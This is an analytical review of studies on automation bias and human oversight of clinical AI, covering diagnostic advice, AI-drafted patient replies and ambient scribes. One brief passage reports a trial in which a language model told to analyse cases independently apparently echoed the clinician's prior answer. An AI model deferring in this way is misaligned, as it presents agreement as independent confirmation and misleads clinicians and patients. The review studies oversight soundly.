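*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. Each suggestion gave the mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the product would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

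| Readers' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy above which review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The last column gives the AI accuracy at which gains and losses balance, *a* = *c*/(*c* + *s*), where *c* is the readers' accuracy when the AI was wrong and *s* is their error rate when it was right. On these figures, even very experienced readers would improve only on an AI that was right less than 72% of the time, though they might behave differently with a better product. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than radiologists meet in practice, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead them but doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

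Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. This supports the claim that skill matters, but such skill takes years to acquire, and a short course may not replace it.

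Readers can also make mistakes when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. In another experiment in the same review, researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that physicians defer to human experts as well as to AI.

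### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Cognitive forcing should help, since a doctor who has already answered can compare that answer with the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the designs also made people follow correct advice less often, so forcing raised both *s* and *c* in the formula.

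Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested cognitive forcing on 48 participants while an AI gradually broke down. The participants were 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students, although the researchers call them all physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after being told that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests. Half of them saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half, the cognitive-forcing group, listened and answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. Everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked.

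The sounds came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order. The researchers edited the AI's verdicts so that its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

| Block | AI accuracy | AI errors | Participants' accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81.5% |
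| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above the AI's, below unaided accuracy |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58.3% |

In the first block, the participants were 81.5% accurate, while the AI alone was 90% accurate (*a* = 0.9). They must therefore have rejected at least 9.5% of its right answers, or about 21% if they also corrected every mistake. In the last block every verdict was wrong, so *c* equals the participants' accuracy, which was 58.3%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

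The researchers had expected the cognitive-forcing group to cope better with the breakdown than the group that saw the advice first. It did no better over the whole experiment and did worse in the last block, where it got 52.1% of answers right (125 of 240), against 64.6% (155 of 240) for the other group. The forcing group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so some participants must have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

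Their ratings suggest a reason. In the forcing group, participants' confidence before seeing the advice fell over the blocks, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement instead of the software. Repeatedly committing to an answer and then seeing the AI disagree may have made this worse. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

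These participants had time, authority and the ability to intervene, but the accuracy figure they had for the AI was no longer true. Listening more carefully could help with a single recording, but someone comparing the AI's results with confirmed diagnoses would have found the breakdown more easily. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to make this comparison than doctors treating patients under time pressure.

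They also offer two possible standards for successful oversight, either that doctor and AI together beat the AI alone or that they do no worse than the doctor alone. The participants failed the first standard in block 1 and the second in blocks 2 to 4. A hospital that has not chosen a standard could call the same results a success or a failure.

Because the order was fixed, fatigue or practice could explain some of the change across blocks. The mismatched sound and picture may have caused part of the unexpected result in block 4. Real malfunctions are also likely to be intermittent or subtler than a steady decline to zero.

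Other experiments give further reasons not to rely on forcing alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms, then reconsidered them while looking at an AI's output. Some changed their classification because the AI had drawn attention to something they had missed, and about as many did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

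A doctor's first answer can also affect a chatbot's advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which some clinicians gave their assessment before a language model offered a second opinion. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the clinician's answer influenced its output. A doctor might then mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

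### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 physicians whom Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

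Assessors who did not know which advice each doctor had received scored the quality of the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups received sound advice on the other three cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points.

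The trial shows that automation bias can persist after training, but it cannot show how much the training helped, because both groups were trained. If untrained doctors given the same planted errors had lost 25 points, compared with the 14 that trained doctors lost, the course would have prevented almost half of the loss, whereas if they had also lost 14, it would have prevented none.

There is little evidence from elsewhere. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, very few of which examined clinicians' knowledge of AI. One found that this knowledge had no effect on performance, and another found that it made performance worse. However, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 university students playing clinicians, a warning about errors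 reduced the bias they picked up from an AI. A warning takes far less time than a 20-hour course, but the students had no medical expertise, and their task was to compare the colours of cells in fictitious tissue samples.

### Explanations and warning lights

In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help doctors notice a biased AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians in 13 American states judged nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, and that some of them saw images intended to explain the AI's predictions. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, according to McKnight's Senior Living, which also reports how the AI changed it. A standard AI raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without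 explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations thus reduced the loss by about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Later work has had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance with medical AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations of a particular decision seemed to work better than general descriptions of the model, although few studies compared the two.

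Some of this variation may come from how much effort it takes to check the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis may have to repeat most of the reasoning.

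The same difficulty could lead doctors to reject good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that on difficult written cases, doctors with the model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors could not readily tell when to accept its advice. The trial did not test this, and some of the doctors may instead have written poor prompts.

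In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list gave no clear benefit.

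When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses still chose the top one in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Spitzer and colleagues think the list may look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. This is surprising because doctors commonly use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors identify errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases, no better than the 25% to 31% among those who saw only a diagnosis. They were more willing to accept right diagnoses, especially when the explanation was faulty. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). The benefit of showing reasoning over a plain diagnosis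 remained after adjusting for whether the output was correct, but became uncertain after adjusting for the radiologists' backgrounds.

GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group. When an AI is 80% accurate, doctors who review its answers do better than the AI alone only if the share of its wrong answers they correct (*c*) is more than four times the share of its right answers they change to wrong ones (*s*). With step-by-step reasoning, the radiologists departed from 6% to 9% of GPT-4's right diagnoses. Since they did worse than GPT-4 alone, they can have reached the right diagnosis in at most little more than a third of the cases it got wrong. Yet they rejected its diagnosis in about 70% of those cases. It seems they often knew or suspected that GPT-4 was wrong but then made a different mistake. A yes-or-no task hides this problem because rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the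 right one.

Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation format works. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 22 clinicians explanations as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The clinicians trusted highlighted text most, and decision trees took the least mental effort, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. Accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable AI, which left little room for any format to improve it.

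The clearest success so far is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the Pakistani training trial. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100% and orange in between.

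Qazi and colleagues found that doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that changing the screen can help doctors who have already had training. However, the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so the average could have risen even if doctors rejected some good recommendations.

The light also gave doctors what was in effect a second opinion from other models, and part of the improvement may have come from that rather than from closer attention. Such a panel can probably catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself, rating recommendations that the researchers had altered. It might be much more confident in its own mistakes, and the other models might share them. The light would then be green when the doctor most needed a warning.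 Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but made clinicians less accurate when the AI appeared highly certain.

### Laboratory tasks and real clinics

Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinics. In most experiments, no patient can come to harm, and the doctor works alone with only a few lines of text about the patient. Each of these conditions could bias the results, and not always in the same direction.

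Participants in these experiments have nothing at stake, so they may not try very hard, in which case the results will exaggerate how often doctors accept wrong advice. But participants can also disagree with the AI without risk, unlike the endocrinologist who doubted the warning about a thyroid nodule. Where the law or the hospital makes overriding the AI risky, the experiments probably understate how often doctors defer to it.

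Participants may also be unusually watchful, because these experiments contain more errors and more disease than ordinary practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with an unusually high proportion of cancers. Working without AI, they found markedly more of the cancers, and raised markedly more false alarms, than the original screening readers had. Doctors who expect errors and disease are likely to question an AI's all-clear more often than they normally would.

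Experiments on doctors working alone could make oversight look worse than it is, because a colleague might catch an error that one doctor misses. But the colleague would need to form a separate opinion. If both have seen the same AI output, they may make the same mistake, and a trainee reviewing a consultant's decision may keep quiet about an error. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a second reviewer would help.

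Patient context probably makes wrong advice easier to catch. A doctor with a real patient can take a temperature or ask when the pain began, whereas Schlicker's participants had only the recording, its visual trace and a few details such as the patient's sex and age group. Context can also mislead a doctor into rejecting good advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to real practice by having 13 family doctors question simulated patients aloud. The AI assistant ran during all 260 consultations, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them.

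Showing doctors the AI's suggestions increased how often their shortlists contained the right diagnosis, from 62.3% of consultations to 74.6%. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first choice agreed with it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestions and 38.8% where they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were hard, and many would have led doctors to the same wrong diagnosis anyway. Counting every such agreement as automation bias will exaggerate the problem unless the experiment also records what doctors do without the AI. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

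Doctors in practice also learn what happens to their patients, which might correct misplaced trust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors this feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In their first experiment, 105 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to it. The doctors learned immediately whether each patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in each category recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

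The doctors treated 89% of the patients labelled as sensitive to the drug and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first category and 51 for the second, when the correct figure for both was 50. Because they treated fewer patients in the second category, they saw fewer recoveries there, which may have made the labels look right. In another experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors did not realise it. Real outcomes usually arrive later and have many possible causes, so they would probably do even less to correct a doctor's misplaced trust.

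The most encouraging evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. But if the assessments were mostly right, doctors who copied them and doctors who checked them could have written much the same notes. To tell the difference, the researchers would need to know what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

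## Checking AI-written messages and visit notes

In the diagnostic experiments, doctors used an AI's advice to form their own opinions. When an AI drafts a visit note or a reply to a patient, its own words can enter the medical record or reach the patient. A clinician is supposed to check them first.

### How the software produces a draft

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) describes a 2024 trial in which a Dutch university hospital gave its clinicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. One language model sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined fixed instructions with the message and parts of the patient's record, such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. A second model, GPT-4, then wrote a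 reply. Clinicians saw the message and the draft together and could start from the draft or a blank page, but the software did not let them send the draft immediately. They could not see the prompt, so they may not have known which parts of the record the model had used.

For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) watched clinicians in England use two ambient scribes. The clinician asked for the patient's consent, started the recording and mostly stopped typing. Software converted the speech to text, and a language model summarised it. After the visit, the clinician checked and corrected the summary and, with one of the systems, also had to copy it into the patient's record by hand.

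A clinician checking an AI-written reply still has the patient's message in front of her, but by the time she checks a visit note, the conversation is over. As Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, she has to rely on her memory, perhaps at the end of a day of similar visits. She may not be able to replay the conversation. For example, the Swedish scribe evaluated in Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues' *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (2026) doesn't store the audio, to protect patients' privacy.

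### Why omissions are hard to catch

Let *D* be the set of statements in the draft and *S* the set of statements that the finished text ought to contain. The draft can then go wrong in two ways:

- a false or unwanted statement is in *D* but not in *S*;
- an omission is in *S* but not in *D*.

A clinician who reads the draft line by line sees everything in *D*, so she has a chance to catch each false statement. To find an omission, she must work out *S* from the patient's message, the record or her memory, and then look for each item in the draft. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, also explains that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. But working out *S* is much of the work of writing the note, which the software was supposed to save.

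AI-written summaries omit some facts because nobody said them aloud during the consultation. Clinicians in the English pilot had to add these, along with drug doses and parts of the patient's history that the summary had missed. A few began to narrate their examinations so that the software could record them, and one general practitioner (GP) felt "a bit more robotic".

Preston and colleagues also worry about small shifts in meaning. If a doctor and patient discuss whether a scan might be useful, the note may record that they agreed on one. The doctor may miss this error when checking the note because the sentence looks plausible. A secretary or another doctor who later acts on the note is even less likely to notice, because they were not in the room.

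### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

In a simulation published in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 draft replies, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

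PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Five noticed the problem with the draft about a child, and only one doctor dealt with all four faulty drafts.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated every edit as proof of a proper check would have counted these cases as successes.

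The results only weakly support the idea that omissions are harder to catch. Two of the errors were false or outdated statements and two were omissions of something urgent, but most doctors missed each of the four. The experiment had so few doctors and errors that it could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

The experiment also cannot distinguish between the two explanations of failed oversight. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggest that the many sound drafts made doctors less vigilant, which fits the design-and-training account. They also suggest that doctors may be so overworked that they eagerly adopt anything that promises relief, which fits the institutional account. But they did not compare doctors who had more time with doctors who had less. Every doctor had a draft to work from, so the experiment does not show how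 many would have recognised ketoacidosis from the parent's message alone.

### Draft replies in everyday use

Clinicians ignore most AI-drafted replies in real inboxes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including American pilots in which staff used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. At a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4%, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software there drafted a reply to every message, even though 80% of messages received no reply, which gave staff more to review. Dutch clinicians began with the draft in 58% of their 919 replies, but only about a quarter of the replies (227) kept more than a trace of its wording. Many of these pilots used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so staff may use drafts from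 newer models more often.

Low use of AI drafts shows that clinicians do not accept every draft. But a doctor who rejects one draft because it is long-winded or too cheerful might still miss a dangerous mistake in a draft she likes.

The Dutch researchers also measured how long each reply took. These are the median times:

| Stage | Blank reply | Reply that kept at least 10% of the draft |
|---|---|---|
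| Before starting to write | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who used the draft spent less time writing but 19 seconds more reading, and the difference in total time could easily be due to chance. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, a typical 53-word draft takes about 13 seconds to read once, which leaves about six of those 19 seconds to compare it with the patient's record. Some clinicians may have checked the facts while editing.

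Other pilots had similar results. In one that Hu and colleagues describe, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. In the New York study, drafts made replies about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that reviewing the drafts might cancel the gain. Drafts may still make the job feel easier. In another pilot in Hu's review, clinicians reported a lighter task load and less exhaustion, although their measured times had not changed.

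### What the Dartmouth study measured

A larger study, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues' *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written. No clinician edited a draft for a live patient, and the researchers did not time anyone. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* nevertheless reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. It describes the study as an analysis of 146,000 conversations, but the researchers used about 144,000 of these to train models and evaluated drafts on three sets of messages with 700 examples in all.

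A language model acting as judge counted the matches (*M*) between the two texts, the additions (*A*) the draft would need and the deletions (*R*). The score is

*F* = 2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *R*)

A score of 1 means the draft needs no changes. The best model scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages, and Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that such drafts would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

The score probably doesn't measure how much time a draft saves. Suppose a doctor's reply would make four points and the draft makes eight, two of which match hers. Then *M* = 2, *A* = 2 and *R* = 6, so *F* is 0.33. With the draft, she has to write two points and delete six instead of writing four. Whether this saves her time depends on how much faster she deletes than writes, and on how long she takes to decide what to delete.

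A good draft can also get a low score, because clinicians differ so much in what they would write. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was only 0.24. The best AI draft matched a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague's reply did.

The study's findings about content bear more directly on oversight. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models with no special instructions did so in 2% of theirs. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft suggested a change in diet, whereas the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor in a hurry could find nothing false in that draft and send it without asking about pregnancy.

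The scoring method also assumes that doctors will edit a draft until it matches what they would have written without it, but the doctors in Biro's study often did not.

### Ontario's twenty approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how the Canadian province chose ambient scribes for its health professionals. Supply Ontario, a purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors, and doctors could buy from them but did not have to. In the first stage of the competition, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators scored the products.

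To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their software without the evaluators present and sent in the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then assessed the notes. The auditors examined the evaluators' comments, rather than running their own tests, and found errors in the notes from all 20 approved vendors.

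| Error | Vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or suggestions about treatment | 9 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed some or all of the mental health information in both tests | 6 |

Some notes included plans for blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others recorded "no masses found", or that the patient was anxious, when neither had been discussed. Omissions were the most common error. The vendors could in principle have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, so the results may make the software look more accurate than it is.

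Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points in the vendor scoring, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Controls against bias, such as errors with unfamiliar accents, were worth 10. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor needed 371 points overall but no minimum on any single criterion, so it could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still passed. The auditor recommended heavier weights and minimum scores. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimums but rejected the heavier weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together gave these matters enough weight.

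In Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), the emergency physician Henry Li raises two objections to the audit. He points out that the tests dated from 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. He adds that doctors remain responsible for verifying every note, as they were when they dictated them. The consultant Will Falk makes a similar point about verification in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026): "Every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes."

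The first objection is fair. Two recordings would be a poor basis for estimating error rates in ordinary visits even if the software had not changed. The second depends on how well doctors review the notes, which the audit did not examine. Some clearly review them carefully. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that he had corrected notes saying that a patient from Iran came from Iraq and that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink. Both errors were false statements in the notes, though, and Haque could not have reported omissions he had missed.

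The two objections are also in some tension. As the software improves, doctors will find fewer errors and may come to expect none. Patients could still be safer overall, but doctors' past success at catching errors becomes a weaker guide to how carefully they will check in future.

The evidence on how well human review works is mixed. *For the record* cites research in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying results from older speech recognition to scribes built on language models, which interpret a conversation as well as transcribing it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16%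 corrected a tenth or less. The GPs who corrected little may have had better software, patients with simpler problems, or lower standards.

### Would an attestation make doctors read?

OntarioMD had advised doctors to check their notes, but the AI scribes had no feature that required doctors to attest that they had done so. The auditor recommended that vendors build one. Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors to determine whether future contracts could require it.

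The same audit criticised Supply Ontario for relying on vendors' own declarations about security and privacy without checking the evidence. A doctor's declaration that she has read a note has the same weakness if nobody checks it, because she can click the box without reading the note. Signatures given under production targets are doubtful for the same reason.

An attestation could still help by reminding a distracted doctor that the text is a draft, and it would stop unreviewed notes from entering the record by default. Some doctors might read more carefully if they had to put their name to a specific claim. But the threat of blame could make matters worse if a hospital used the attestations to defend itself after an error and did nothing about the doctor's workload. Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability reliably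 corrects over-reliance on automation.

Sanmark and colleagues' study of the Swedish scribe comes closer to showing what a compulsory step achieves. Clinicians could not transfer a note to the medical record until a mandatory review period had passed, and site managers could monitor how often they edited notes. For edited notes, the median editing time was 93 seconds, and it did not fall significantly as clinicians gained experience. That counts against the idea that they steadily lost interest in checking. However, the researchers had to exclude 138,196 notes with no recorded editing. Clinicians may have accepted these notes unchanged, corrected them later in the medical record or thrown them away. Timing started only with the first edit, so the excluded notes may include some that clinicians read carefully and found no reason to change. Several authors are affiliated with Tandem Health,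 which makes the scribe.

During a forced wait, the doctor may answer the phone instead of reading the draft. Reading it is not always enough either. The doctors in Biro's study knew that their task was to review the drafts, and those who edited a faulty draft without noticing the error could honestly have attested to reviewing it.

To test whether doctors check the notes they attest to, a hospital could compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. It would need patients' consent to keep the recordings for a while, and patients would lose some of the privacy that the Swedish scribe protects. For replies to patients, the hospital could insert known errors into a few drafts and have the software block those drafts from being sent. Either method would measure which errors doctors catch, which can't be inferred from a click of approval.

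### Promised savings and the time to check

Preston and colleagues argue that the usual case for ambient scribes undermines itself. Hospitals introduce scribes to save time and rely on clinicians to catch the errors. But the promise of saved time creates an expectation, perhaps unspoken, that checking will be quick. Since most notes seem good enough, slow, careful review starts to look inefficient. Clinicians then check less, and the hospital loses the safeguard that made the scribe seem acceptable.

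Their paper is a viewpoint with no new data. If they are right, hospitals that adopt AI scribes are likely to fill the saved time with other work, and clinicians are likely to check the notes less carefully.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* summarises a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall (9.1 to 17.7). For a doctor who sees 24 patients in eight hours, 16 minutes is 40 seconds per patient. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, adds that weekly visits rose modestly.

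Large totals for time saved can mislead because the saving per doctor may be small. Ekstrom reports that more than 7,000 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation in ten weeks, which is less than 14 minutes per doctor per week.

The rise in visits fits Preston and colleagues' first prediction, but it was small and does not show whether managers demanded the extra appointments. The second prediction remains untested because nobody measured how many errors remained in the notes. Doctors may have saved only 16 minutes because they spent much of the time they gained on careful checks. Other evidence suggests that some do. Clinicians in the English pilot spent enough time adding and rearranging information to offset the expected gains, and some primary care staff stopped using the system. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence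 scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, a scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%, but the whole visit, including review, was not significantly shorter. Ekstrom regards the effect of automation bias on AI-written notes as an open question.

Preston and colleagues also assume that people check less well when they are short of time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested a version of this in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. In their study, 129 members of the public saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a facial recognition system that they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and answered again.

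Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials when they had seen the faces for two seconds and in 14.8% when they had seen them for ten, so time pressure made them rely more on the system. This was often sensible, because their first answers were worse under pressure and the system was usually right. The system's help raised their accuracy most in the two-second trials.

When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. This is roughly the pattern Hua and colleagues had predicted, but the differences between viewing times were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to rule out a real effect. Hua and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people with a reliable automated aid searched medical X-rays less thoroughly under time pressure, and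 another in which luggage screeners relied more on automation when they had to hurry.

So there is reasonable evidence that time pressure increases reliance, but much less that it makes people accept more errors. The comparison with clinical work is also loose, because the participants always formed their own opinion first and had to look at every pair of faces. A doctor given a draft may never form her own opinion first, and if she runs out of time, she can sign the draft without reading it.

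### A day with forty drafts

An example with invented figures shows how many errors could reach patients when a doctor lacks time to check every draft. She receives 40 draft replies a day, and 5% of them, or two, are wrong. A careful check takes two minutes, so checking them all would take 80 minutes, but she has only 30. She checks 15 and sends the other 25 unread. If she chooses the 15 at random and catches every error in them, she stops an average of 0.75 wrong drafts a day. The other 1.25 reach patients, which adds up to 275 over 220 working days.

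She probably will not catch every error in the drafts she checks. Let *n* be the number of drafts she checks and *c* the chance that she catches an error when she does. The number of wrong drafts she stops each day is then

2 × (*n*/40) × *c*

| Chance of catching an error | 15 drafts checked | All 40 checked |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.25 stopped | 0.67 stopped |
| Two thirds | 0.50 stopped | 1.33 stopped |

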